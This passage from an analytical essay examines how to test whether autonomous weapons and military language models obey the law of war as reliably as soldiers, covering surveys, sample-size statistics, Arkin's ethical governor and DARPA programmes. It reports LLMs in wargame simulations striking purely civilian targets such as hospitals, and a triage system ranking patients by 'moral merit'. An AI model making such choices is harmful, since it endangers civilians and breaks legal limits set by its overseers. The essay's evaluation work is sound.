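Type Investigations (2007) gives a higher figure for soldiers who would report a killing, 55 per cent, and 40 per cent for Marines. *Warfare* restates these figures as up to 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines who would not report one, and counts this in favour of machines. The Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V Operation Iraqi Freedom 06-08* (2008) puts the 2006 share of soldiers who would report a killing at 45.5 per cent, adjusted to represent a junior male soldier nine months into his tour. That is close to Warner and colleagues' 44 per cent, but it is unclear why both are lower than 55 per cent.

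All of these figures count soldiers as willing to report a killing only if they agreed or strongly agreed on a five-point scale. It is a mistake to say that the rest would not report one, because they include everyone who chose the middle of the scale, and some of them might well report a comrade if they actually saw a killing.

The survey also covered attitudes to civilians in general. Human Rights First reports that 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that all noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, while 17 per cent of each group thought that all of them should be treated as insurgents. The Army's acting surgeon general argued that the troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. But about 10 per cent of those questioned admitted that they had abused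 noncombatants or damaged their property, the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports. She was still right that attitudes are a poor guide to conduct, since more than half of the soldiers did not agree that all noncombatants deserve respect, while 6 per cent said they had hit or kicked one.

### Why the survey gives no violation rate

The questions about behaviour are closer to what a tester needs, but the answers show only how many soldiers committed an act, not how often they did so. A soldier who kicked one man in a year counts the same as one who kicked someone every week. The survey also did not record how many civilians each soldier dealt with. Seventy-seven of the 1,320 soldiers said they had hit or kicked someone. If each soldier had met 50 civilians, that would be at least 1.2 assaults per 1,000 meetings, but if each had met 500, the minimum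 would be 0.12.

The survey also measured the wrong acts for judging a weapon. An armed drone cannot kick anyone, so it would score better than the soldiers on that question however badly it chose its targets. The survey did not ask soldiers whether they had unlawfully shot someone. Warner and colleagues explain that, to encourage honest answers, the questions concerned attitudes and somewhat subjective behaviour, such as damage "when it was not necessary". This was sensible for a survey meant to improve training, but the most famous figures on soldiers' ethics therefore do not measure how often soldiers kill unlawfully.

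Official records cover killings, but only those that somebody reports. The Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General thinks willingness to report almost certainly conflicts with the strong bonds soldiers form on deployment. Morale rose between the 2006 and 2007 surveys, and willingness to report a killing fell slightly. A close-knit unit may therefore fight well and still leave an incomplete record of its own violations. Having several witnesses does not help if they are all friends who agree to keep quiet.

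Increased reporting of violations can distort the Arkin test. Suppose an army's soldiers commit 100 violations a year, each with one witness. If 36 per cent of witnesses report what they saw, the army records 36 violations. If training raises the share to 59 per cent, as it did for stated willingness to report in the brigade Warner and colleagues studied, the army records 59, although its soldiers behave no worse. Its machines then have an easier standard to meet because its soldiers appear to behave worse.

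A machine that stores its sensor data may leave a much fuller record than soldiers do, provided the army keeps the files and someone reviews them. If testers then compare that record with the soldiers' partial one, the machine looks worse than it is. Outcome bias in investigations can skew the result the other way, and nobody knows which error is larger.

### A human rate that moves

Even a perfect record of soldiers' conduct would not give one stable number, because conduct can change. In the brigade that Warner and colleagues studied, leaders taught ethics to their immediate subordinates, who then taught their own, in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes built around clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. After the training, the share of soldiers who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from 14 to 5 per cent, and the share who had seen a comrade mistreat a civilian fell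 from 9 to 3 per cent. The fall in hitting and kicking could easily be due to chance.

The study had no untrained control group, and soldiers who had just heard their leaders' views on the subject may have become less willing to admit to abuse. Warner and colleagues reply that both surveys were anonymous, that the second took place at least three months after the training, and that soldiers' conduct usually gets worse as a tour goes on. These are good replies, but they do not rule out that soldiers learned which answers to give. If the improvement was real, a machine that matched the brigade's conduct in the summer of 2007 could have fallen short of the brigade's conduct the following spring.

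Exposure to combat was the strongest predictor of abuse. Each extra point on a 45-point scale of combat experiences was associated with about 7 per cent higher odds that a soldier had hit someone or damaged property unnecessarily. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside their base scored 11 points higher on average than the others, which implies roughly double the odds. Post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict abuse once the researchers controlled for combat exposure.

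The survey questions concern deliberate rough treatment, so they mostly measure the kind of human misconduct where a machine's advantage is least in doubt. They provide little evidence about the mistakes soldiers make when fighting is confusing.

### Decisions to shoot in a simulator

Simulators solve two of the survey's problems, because the experimenter knows how many decisions each person made and which were wrong. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (2012), Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans had 36 police officers respond to filmed suspects who appeared suddenly and either drew a gun and fired or surrendered. The officers shot at surrendering suspects more often when a device could fire small plastic bullets at them, which was meant to make them anxious. Heller's figure of almost one in five comes from research of this kind.

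The figure does not mean that soldiers shoot one in five of the people who surrender to them, since no army could function if they did. Officers in such an experiment know that an armed suspect may appear at any moment, and many armed suspects do appear. At a real checkpoint almost every driver is harmless, and soldiers know this from hours of experience. Officers in the simulator also have only a fraction of a second to decide, whereas many prisoners surrender slowly and from a distance.

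A simulator is much better at showing differences in error rates than absolute rates. It can show how much worse people perform when they are frightened, and it could show whether a machine does better than they do on the same scenes. The high error rate in simulators makes these differences easier to detect. A tester needs only about 155 independent decisions on each side to distinguish an error rate of 20 per cent from one of 10 per cent. Unlawful shootings in the field are presumably far rarer, so comparing their rates would require far larger samples.

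### How many engagements a test needs

Suppose a force will accept a machine only if it commits fewer than one violation in 1,000 engagements. If the machine's true rate is *p*, the chance that it commits no violations in *n* independent engagements is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, this chance falls below 5 per cent at 2,995 engagements. About 3,000 trials without a violation are therefore enough to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, as long as the trials are independent and represent the conditions of use. If the machine commits one violation during the trials, showing the same thing takes about 4,740 trials in total.

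A machine that meets the standard can easily fail such a test. If its true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a violation. Even at 1 in 10,000, it would fail about a quarter of the time.

The Arkin test is harder to run than this, because the tester has to estimate the human rate as well. Suppose humans commit 1 violation per 1,000 engagements and the machine commits 1 per 2,000. The number of engagements required on each side is roughly

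*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) + *p*ₘ(1 − *p*ₘ)] / (*p*ₕ − *p*ₘ)²

where *p*ₕ and *p*ₘ are the human and machine rates. The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the machine better to 5 per cent when the two are really equal, and the 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The answer is about 37,000 engagements for the humans and another 37,000 for the machine. A fleet of 100 machines, each fighting once a day, would need a year to produce its half.

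Lucas requires the machine only to equal humans, which is no easier to show. If the two rates are identical, a tester who demands proof that the machine is no worse will pass it only 5 per cent of the time, however long the trials go on. In practice, "at least as reliably" therefore has to mean "not worse by more than a stated margin", and Lucas does not state one. If both rates are 1 in 1,000 and the force wants to rule out a machine rate of 1.5 in 1,000 or more, it needs about 49,000 engagements by humans and the same number by the machine.

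A small trial can find "no significant difference" between humans and a machine even when the machine is much worse. Suppose the machine commits 5 violations in 1,000 engagements and soldiers commit 1 in the same number. The machine's rate is five times as high, but if both were equally likely to commit violations, a split at least this bad for the machine would occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time, so the usual test finds no significant difference. If that counted as a pass, a tester could make passing more likely by collecting less data. The force must therefore be required to show that the machine is good enough, not merely fail to show that it is worse.

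### Shared faults and a watching enemy

These calculations assume that engagements are independent, which is often false for machines. Every copy of a weapon may run the same software. If one copy mistakes a crutch for a rifle in a certain light, the others probably will too, so testing 1,000 copies in that scene reveals little more than testing one.

Suppose testers put a machine through 3,000 engagements, 100 in each of 30 villages, and it commits no violations. If the machine behaves the same way every time in a given village, the testers have in effect run only 30 trials, and the true violation rate could be as high as 9.5 per cent. If its results within a village are only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 275 independent ones. The rate could then still be about 1.1 per cent, eleven times the 0.1 per cent limit the testers would have calculated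 by treating every run as independent.

Soldiers are not fully independent either. They share training, and an officer's unlawful order can lead a whole company to break the law together. But soldiers differ in eyesight, experience and temper, and one of them may refuse the order. Machines running the same software lack this natural variation, which would limit the effect of a fault. An update can also change the behaviour of every copy at once, so the results of earlier trials may no longer apply.

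An enemy can push a machine's violation rate above the one measured in trials by looking for its faults. Suppose a vision system mistakes a particular striped awning for a rocket launcher. If the awning appears in one scene in 10,000, testers who run 3,000 random scenes have a 74 per cent chance of never seeing the mistake. An enemy who discovers it can hang striped awnings over every stall in a market and film what happens. The rate from the trials is accurate only when nobody is arranging the scenes. Testers can hire people to look for such faults first, but this produces a list of faults to fix rather than a violation rate.

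### Different errors in one total

A single total also does not show which rules a machine breaks. One machine might commit ten violations by shooting men who are surrendering, and another by failing to give feasible warnings before destroying buildings. Few commanders would consider the two machines interchangeable, even though their totals match. The total also omits mistaken decisions to hold fire, because a machine that lets a lawful target escape has broken no rule. A machine that rarely fires can therefore have an excellent record even if it fails to stop enemies who then reach a village.

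Testers could instead require the machine to beat humans separately on each type of violation. This would give the people at risk more protection but require more testing. Suppose there are five types, and the trials for each have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a machine is truly better. If the five results are independent, a machine that is better in every respect has only a 33 per cent chance of passing them all. For its overall chance to be 80 per cent, each set of trials would need a detection rate above 95 per cent.

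### Language models choosing targets

Experiments on language models, the technology behind chatbots, show why these distinctions matter. Armies are considering such models mainly for planning and advice, so the experiments test which targets a planner chooses, not how well a weapon recognises them. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises, 30 with each of three models. In each crisis, six copies of one model each played an unnamed country for 14 turns. Each turn, every country could take up to three of 30 possible actions, ranging from sending messages to bombing a hospital.

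Drinkall counted strikes on purely civilian targets, which violate the principle of distinction, separately from strikes on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, which may be lawful.

| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 | 20.90 |
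| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 18.33 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 | 15.67 |

LLaMA-3.1's combined total of civilian and dual-use strikes is only a third higher than Gemini-2.5's, but it made almost four times as many strikes on civilian targets. The combined total hides this difference, which matters most under the law, because dual-use strikes are so common.

Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of deaths, averaged from three historical attacks: 5 for a bridge, 86 for a refugee camp, 210 for a hospital. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that stopped after one or two decisions would have missed this rise. The numbers are useful for comparing models, but Drinkall warns against reading them as forecasts of real deaths, since they don't account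 for warnings, the time of day or how crowded a place is.

The samples are also smaller than they look. A simulation can contain 252 actions, but the same model plays all six countries, which react to one another, so the actions are far from independent. Drinkall rightly treats the whole simulation as the unit of analysis, which leaves 30 per model. Gemini-2.5 struck a civilian target in 5 of its 30 simulations, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 35 per cent. Newer models have replaced all three, so the figures are better evidence about the method than about what an army could buy today.

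The experiment cannot show whether any of the models would pass the Arkin test, because no humans played. Drinkall acknowledges that it offers "no baseline for acceptable behaviour" and suggests that later researchers compare the models' choices with people's. Half of the actions on the list involved force, which Drinkall accepts may have encouraged aggression. Officers given the same list might never choose the refugee camp, or some might choose it because they were only playing a game.

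*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) put people and language models through the same wargame, a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts played it, and the models simulated the teams' decisions in separate runs. The models and the experts largely agreed at a high level but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices, though such traits would presumably make a great deal of difference to a human team's choices.

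This is much closer to the comparison Lucas asks for, but it measures escalation rather than compliance with the law. A team can escalate a crisis lawfully by attacking a warship, or break the law in a minor skirmish by shelling a clinic. The experts' choices may also differ from what the law requires, so when a model chooses differently from them, someone still has to judge which choice was right.

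A third approach is a written examination. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests language models against military rules. It does not cover long-range planning, uncertain sensors, jammed communications or an enemy's deceptions, so the paper treats a high score as evidence of competence on structured questions, "not as readiness for autonomous use". The paper also proposes that procurement officers use the benchmark to screen models before buying them. That is reasonable if they use it only to rule models out. They should reject a model that cannot answer simple questions about the rules, but one that answers them all may still fail when its information is unclear and somebody is trying to deceive it.

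### Measuring how hard a case is

In January 2024 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early military research, invited proposals for a programme in its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). According to that document, the programme aims to develop benchmarks that objectively measure how ethically difficult a future use of autonomy is and how ready a system is to perform in it. The programme is unrelated to Google DeepMind's robot-safety benchmark, also called ASIMOV.

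In December 2024, DARPA announced that it had awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024). Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, describes a two-phase, 24-month programme and compares the intended scale with technology readiness levels, which engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how mature an invention is. If the work began when DARPA awarded the contracts, it should finish around the end of 2026. DARPA also funded *REBAR* (2026), which proposes a "Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness".

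With a scale of difficulty, testers could compare the machine with the soldiers separately on easy and hard cases, even if both kinds of case arose in the same town.

But different things are hard for people and machines. Glare from snow might blind a camera but barely affect a soldier, while a dark night hampers a soldier without a thermal sight but not a machine with one. A scale based on what is hard for people would rate the snow scene as easy and make the machine's failure look inexcusable, and a scale based on what is hard for machines would do the same to the soldier at night. Moral difficulty is also distinct from difficulty in seeing, since deciding whether to bomb a headquarters beside a school is hard even when both buildings are clearly visible. Testers would probably need separate ratings for seeing, for judging and for the time available.

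### What a fair human baseline needs

Researchers who evaluate AI have begun to set rules for comparing models with people. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and found that the methods were often too weak or too poorly documented to support claims that a model outperforms people. They argue that baselines need rigour and transparency, and they offer recommendations and a checklist for choosing participants, running the test and reporting the results.

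For the Arkin test, this advice means that participants should come from the population the machine would replace, so students and online volunteers are unsuitable for testing a machine meant for a checkpoint in a war zone. People and machine should face the same cases under comparable instructions. Participants also need a reason to try, because a soldier who is bored after eighty scenes does not show how he would behave on guard. If the developer lets the machine attempt each scene ten times and reports the best attempt, the soldiers should also get ten attempts and be scored the same way, though it would be better to give both only one.

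Sample size is a serious obstacle. A soldier who shoots too readily in one scene will tend to do so in others, so 100 decisions by one soldier provide less information than 100 decisions by different soldiers. If each soldier judged 100 scenes, a force would need 370 soldiers to collect the 37,000 human decisions in the earlier example. With a correlation of only 0.02 between one soldier's decisions, it would need about 1,100 soldiers to get the same precision as 37,000 independent decisions.

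Testing mainly the scenes in which people are known to go wrong could greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose soldiers act unlawfully in 20 per cent of hard scenes and a machine in 10 per cent, and hard scenes make up 1 per cent of all engagements. If neither errs in easy scenes, their overall rates are 2 and 1 per 1,000. Showing that difference would take about 18,500 random engagements each for the soldiers and the machine, but only about 155 each if every scene were hard. Testers would still need to know how common hard scenes are in the field, but an army could measure that without waiting for anyone to break the law.

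The weak point is the assumption about easy scenes. It is fairly safe for soldiers, who seldom shoot a farmer standing in plain view, but much less safe for a machine, which may fail on something no person would find difficult, such as a farmer in an unusual hat. If the machine made one such mistake in every 500 easy scenes, its overall rate would be about 3 per 1,000, which is worse than the soldiers' rate, even if it did better than they did in every hard scene on the test. The machine therefore also has to be tested on many thousands of ordinary scenes, varied enough that each one counts as a new trial.

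## Turning a human standard into a design

A test is applied to a finished machine. To build one, engineers need rules, numbers or examples, because they cannot simply program a machine to "comply as reliably as a human". Engineers and regulators have tried to supply these by writing the law into software, copying the decisions of trusted people, and inventing a model human with fixed abilities.

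### Writing the law into software

The best-known attempt to encode the law is Arkin's ethical governor, which he named after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe it as a "bolt-on" component between a robot's control software and the hardware that carries out its commands. It works in six steps.

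1. The control software proposes an attack. In the prototype, it does so whenever it identifies an enemy target.
2. The governor turns data from the sensors and the mission plan into statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility". The robot must also have identified the target with enough certainty. If it has not, it can move to get a better look.
3. The governor checks these statements against a list of prohibitions taken from the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. If even one prohibition applies, the robot may not fire. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot asks friendly troops to take a prisoner.
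4. The governor checks whether the rules of engagement oblige the robot to attack. Unless at least one obligation applies, the robot holds its fire, even if the law would permit an attack.
5. The governor estimates the civilian harm from different weapons, firing patterns and firing positions, and looks for a combination that would probably destroy the target with little harm.
6. If it finds an acceptable combination, it releases the weapon. Otherwise it suppresses the attack.

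In symbols, the governor releases an attack *a* only if

not (*F*₁ or *F*₂ or … *F*ₙ), and (*O*₁ or *O*₂ or … *O*ₖ), and *H*(*a*) ≤ *L*

where each *F* is a prohibition, each *O* is an obligation, *H*(*a*) is the expected civilian harm and *L* is the most harm that the target can justify.

Arkin and his co-authors ran the prototype in simulation, on a scenario loosely based on a real event. A drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside an area where it is allowed to attack, and its control software proposes to fire on them. The governor blocks the attack because one prohibition covers targets close to cultural landmarks, and the cemetery counts as one. It also reports the reason to the commander. The prohibition applied because somebody had classed cemeteries as landmarks and given the drone this cemetery's location. If the soldiers had buried their comrade in an open field, that prohibition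 would not have applied.

Nothing in this procedure compares the robot with human soldiers. The governor would block and allow the same attacks however often human troops broke the law. Arkin built it because he hoped robots could outperform soldiers, but human conduct matters only later, if testers compare the robot's violations with those of soldiers.

The procedure requires only that the robot has "sufficiently" identified the target. A human error rate could help to set the governor's threshold for certainty. Suppose soldiers wrongly identify 1 in 100 of the people they fire at. An engineer who wanted the robot to do no worse could let it fire only when it is at least 99 per cent certain, provided that its estimates of certainty are accurate.

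It is not obvious how to set *L*. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, a 2013 article by Sharkey and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, separates an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is to find the weapon and aim that will do the least damage around a given target, and the hard one is to decide whether destroying the target is worth the civilian lives. The governor's search over weapons addresses the easy problem, but somebody must still enter the answer to the hard one. Officers do not agree on that answer, and their limits for the same headquarters differed severalfold.

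A companion module shows what can happen when a designer supplies such numbers. It adds points for "guilt" when an attack does more damage than the robot predicted, and it switches off weapons as the total rises, starting with the most destructive. In one simulation, the robot predicts no civilian harm but kills two civilians and badly damages a building. Its score is

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

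and at 100 it loses all its weapons. Each civilian death counts for 1 point. The 50 and the 25 are penalties for exceeding the permitted civilian deaths and property damage by one step, and the 0.75 reflects a mission of medium importance. A more important mission would have a lower multiplier, so the same deaths would produce less guilt.

Arkin and colleagues chose these weights arbitrarily to demonstrate the software, and they warn against using them in real missions. Even so, the weights imply a moral position. A single friendly casualty has infinite weight and would switch off every weapon at once, whereas civilian deaths within the permitted number add at most 0.75 points each, so 130 of them would not switch off the last weapon.

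Sharkey and Suchman also object to the name "guilt", arguing that a neutral term such as "weapons disabler" would be less likely to mislead officials. That is a fair complaint about the label, and Arkin and his co-authors say the robot feels nothing.

| What the engineer must write down | Who could supply it |
|---|---|
| Prohibitions | military lawyers |
| Obligations to attack | commanders, through the rules of engagement |
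| Protected places and permitted areas of attack | intelligence staff and mission planners |
| Importance of the target | the commander |
| Certainty required before firing | no agreed source |
| Civilian harm that each level of importance justifies | no agreed source |

### Definitions, vague words and conflicting rules

Even the rules that lawyers can supply are hard to encode. The governor's checks depend on the robot correctly identifying a lawful target, but Sharkey and Suchman say nobody has a definition of a civilian that an engineer could turn into a recognition algorithm. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the First Additional Protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.

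A negative definition would be enough if combatants were easy to recognise, because the robot could treat everyone else as a civilian. That might nearly work when uniformed armies fight in open country. It fails when a man in ordinary clothes is digging beside a road, because he may be burying a bomb or a water pipe. Engineers can now train a vision system on labelled pictures without defining "civilian". But somebody still has to label the man with the shovel, and people who disagree about whether he is a civilian will label him differently.

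Schieman identifies three further difficulties that would remain even if a machine could see perfectly. One is that legal rules vary in kind. They can be as concrete as the chess rule that white moves first or as abstract as a duty to treat people with respect, and they can require, permit or forbid an action. The governor can represent only prohibitions and obligations to attack, so the duty to take feasible precautions does not fit easily. Programmers could replace that duty with concrete prohibitions, such as "do not fire until a second sensor has confirmed the target", but a lawyer would first have to decide which prohibitions capture it.

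Vague words are another difficulty. A treaty rule requiring "reasonable precautions" can be very strict or very lax, depending on the standard of reasonableness. The governor requires each condition to be true or false, so somebody has to set that standard before the robot fires.

The remaining difficulty Schieman raises is that a machine has to consider many rules together. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers have generally read as a ban on assassination, although the sentence does not mention assassination. Vehicles that carry the wounded are a harder case. The Geneva Conventions protect those marked with a red cross or red crescent, but in counterinsurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles that appeared to be giving medical care. Fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence.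 Whether to fire therefore depends on the treaty, its purpose, the local rules and how the enemy has been behaving. The governor settles conflicts cautiously, by always putting a prohibition ahead of an obligation, but lawyers must first decide what each prohibition covers.

### What language models change

Recent language models make two of these difficulties much smaller. Arkin's approach requires programmers to translate each rule into logic, but a language model can read a treaty, a field manual and a mission's rules of engagement in ordinary English and answer a question that depends on all of them. It can therefore handle rules of different kinds, and many rules at once, though it may still make mistakes.

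Vague words cause a different problem for a language model, because it will apply some standard even if nobody has chosen one. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) examined this in emergency triage, where staff decide how urgently each patient needs care. Across 1,248 case variants, the researchers compared each model's decisions with its own probability estimates to work out how heavily it weighed a missed emergency against a false alarm. The default weights varied substantially between models, and clinicians could not easily anticipate them.

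Suppose a weapon fires whenever the probability that a person is an attacker is at least *t*. This threshold implies that the death of a harmless person is *t*/(1 − *t*) times as bad as letting an attacker through. If *t* is 90 per cent, the ratio is 9, and if *t* is 99 per cent, the ratio is 99. An engineer who leaves the decision to a language model still builds in such a ratio, but does not know what it is.

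Stating the priorities in the prompt helped, particularly with more capable models. The Claude models shifted in the right direction, but generally by less than instructed. An army could therefore write down the ratio it wants, but would have to measure whether the model used it.

Schieman's more basic worry is that a machine that learns lawful conduct from examples might learn a pattern that closely resembles the ban on attacking civilians, and nobody could tell where the two differ. He also thought that these systems coped badly with cases unlike their training data. This objection has weakened, because newer models handle unfamiliar cases much better and can state the rule. But a model may still break a rule it can state, and the models that struck civilian targets in Drinkall's simulations could presumably have stated the rule against doing so.

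Schieman has some sympathy for the reply that only compliance matters, and the Arkin test also counts violations regardless of how the machine reached its decisions. A designer could combine the two methods by using a language model to describe the scene and a governor to apply a few absolute prohibitions. The governor would then block an attack on any hospital the machine had recognised, regardless of any argument for attacking it, but the machine might still fail to recognise a hospital.

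### Copying people the army trusts

Where the law allows a range of decisions, engineers could copy the decision-making of someone whose judgement the army already trusts. DARPA's *In the Moment* programme studies this approach, mainly in battlefield triage. Announcing the programme, DARPA (2022) observed that two seasoned leaders might make different decisions in the same situation. DARPA (2023) lists separate teams for measuring the human decision-makers, building systems that match them, and evaluating the results.

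Researchers first have to decide which features of a person to copy. DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) defines a "key decision-making attribute" as something other than competence and expertise that shapes an expert's difficult decisions. Examples include the expert's values and how much information they need before deciding. DARPA has no standard list, so each team chooses its own attributes.

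To measure an attribute, researchers ask people to make hard choices between patients. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes one attribute as a preference for saving as many lives as possible. A medic who scores high on it may treat several moderately injured people before one severely injured person if more will survive that way. People are not perfectly consistent, so the researchers turn each person's answers into a probability distribution, which shows the person's usual preference and how much it varies. They then compare this distribution with the machine's using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and rises as they differ more. Their early analysis suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 questions per person in each scenario. They used far fewer, and about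 12 per attribute proved too few in one trial.

Making a machine's decisions reflect a human attribute can be fairly simple. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) gave language models a written description of an attribute such as fairness and told them to decide as someone with a high or low level of it would. They also collected five answers under each instruction and took a weighted vote, in which an answer given under the opposite instruction counted against the choice it picked.

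The test had 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes. Without instructions, the best model, a version of Llama 2, chose the answer expressing a high level of the attribute 49 per cent of the time. With instructions and voting, it chose the intended answer in 83 per cent of cases when the target was high and 86 per cent when it was low. The same method did not reliably improve another model, Falcon. The researcher who wrote each scenario labelled its answers by attribute, and at least one other reviewed the labels. The scores therefore measure how well a model followed the researchers' idea of fairness, not how closely it resembled a particular medic.

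*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which an instruction changes whom a system treats first. A thief and the person who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more seriously. The unadjusted system treats the thief first, but when its instructions emphasise moral desert, it treats the other person first because he has more "moral merit".

If both had been soldiers wounded in battle, the second choice would have been unlawful. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. A medic who bandages a comrade's broken arm while an enemy prisoner bleeds to death breaks the same rule, however much other medics trust him. An engineer who copies trusted people therefore needs a legal check to avoid copying their unlawful preferences.

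### Does a similar machine earn more trust?

In the Moment rests on the hypothesis that people will hand more decisions to a machine that decides as they do. Cohn and colleagues first tested this with 32 people, including military medics, emergency physicians and nurses. They looked at two preferences, one for saving as many lives as possible and one for treating patients likely to recover well. Similarity between person and machine did not significantly predict trust for either preference. In the next trial, the researchers gave participants clearer information about how serious the injuries were. Similarity then predicted trust for the preference for saving lives, but results for the other preference remained weak.

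The researchers then rescored the second trial with a new method that compared each person's answers with those of a larger group. This time similarity predicted trust for both attributes. The new method may well be better, but they developed it after the old one gave a disappointing result, so it needs confirmation with new participants.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, provide stronger evidence from 64 military medical staff. They measured other attributes, including whether medics favour their own unit and how much they protect their own safety. When the machine was matched on a single attribute, the correlation between similarity and trust was about 0.22, so similarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. But when participants had to choose between a machine matched to them on several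 attributes and an unadjusted one, they chose the matched machine 85 per cent of the time. People can consistently prefer one adviser to another without trusting it much more.

British researchers ran similar trials in October 2025. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 article from Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, the medics learned only afterwards that the "medic" whose decisions they had judged was an AI system. This was a sensible precaution, because it kept general attitudes to AI from affecting the ratings. The article gives no results.

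In the Moment lets engineers set a machine to decide as a particular person or group would, without trying to settle disagreements among experts. For the Arkin test, *h* would then be an identifiable person or group, whose answers could supply the missing number for *L*. But the army would still have to choose whose answers to use. An officer who would accept 200 civilian deaths in an attack on a headquarters may readily trust a machine that accepts the same number, while another officer would be appalled by it. The programme measures how much the person who delegates the decision trusts the machine, and the civilians near the headquarters have no say.

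Cohn and colleagues think their methods could also apply to rules of engagement. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an article by the programme contractor Kitware, describes a second phase that began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity. Applying the methods to combat would be harder, because a triage question usually specifies who is hurt and how badly, while a machine in combat would have to work out who was an enemy even if it had copied an officer's priorities perfectly.

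### A driver made of numbers

Regulators of automated driving based their standard on a model driver rather than on how real drivers behave. UN Regulation 157, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe, covers cars that keep their lane and control their speed for long periods without further commands. Where the regulation sets no specific requirement, a car must avoid collisions at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could, in the wording reproduced by Lexploria, a legal research site.

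An annex specifies this driver's reaction times and braking. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.59 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of the acceleration due to gravity. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares this model with a simpler one based on another paragraph of the regulation. That model's driver reacts in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

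Suppose a stationary obstacle appears in front of a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour. The competent and careful driver stops after about 42 metres, about 19 before braking and 23 while braking. The simpler model stops after about 29 metres, and almost all of the difference comes from its faster reaction. If the obstacle appears 35 metres away, an automated car that hits it does no worse than the careful driver on this measure, but worse than the simpler model.

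These numbers may not describe real drivers. In simulations of 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in, one of the annex's driver models generally braked later than the real drivers had. A stipulated driver is still useful in practice because manufacturers know the standard before they start work, they all face the same one, and critics can object to a particular number.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published a more elaborate model in 2022. Its imaginary driver is never drunk, tired or distracted and always watches the developing danger. The driver's reaction time varies with the situation. It is measured from the moment events begin to differ from what a driver would have expected, and Waymo's researchers estimated it from human responses in recorded crashes and near-crashes.

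Waymo then reconstructed 16 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated each one from the position of the car that had to react to another road user's mistake. The model driver avoided 10 of the 16 crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent. Waymo's own software avoided 12 and reduced the risk by 93 per cent. A difference of two crashes is weak evidence that the software is better, especially since Waymo built both the software and the benchmark. But the benchmark was demanding, because it left out the drunkenness and distraction that lower the average driver's performance.

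### Why driving was easier

People broadly agree that a collision is bad, so the regulators did not have to decide how many pedestrian deaths were acceptable for the sake of a lane change. A model driver can brake to avoid a crash. But some killing in war is lawful, so a model commander would need a rule for when to attack despite the expected deaths.

Driving also produces plentiful data, while armies have no comparable record of decisions to fire. Researchers can check whether a proposed reaction time is realistic by studying millions of ordinary journeys, as well as near-crashes recorded by cameras and sensors.

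Traffic law also changes slowly, and braking distances do not change between missions, whereas rules of engagement can change overnight. An enemy who learns that a machine will not fire at ambulances may start moving ammunition in them.

In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) thinks critics exaggerate such differences. City traffic has unwritten rules, police officers who override the traffic lights, and drivers who break the law, so a car may need as much judgement as a weapon that separates soldiers from civilians. Dombrovszki accepts that deception is common in war but argues that everyone wants combatants and civilians to be clearly distinguishable.

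The comparison with traffic is a good answer to anyone who says that machines can never cope with a complicated scene. The claim about deception is much less convincing, because a fighter who hides among civilians benefits when the enemy cannot tell them apart, whereas a pedestrian almost never gains from being mistaken for something else.

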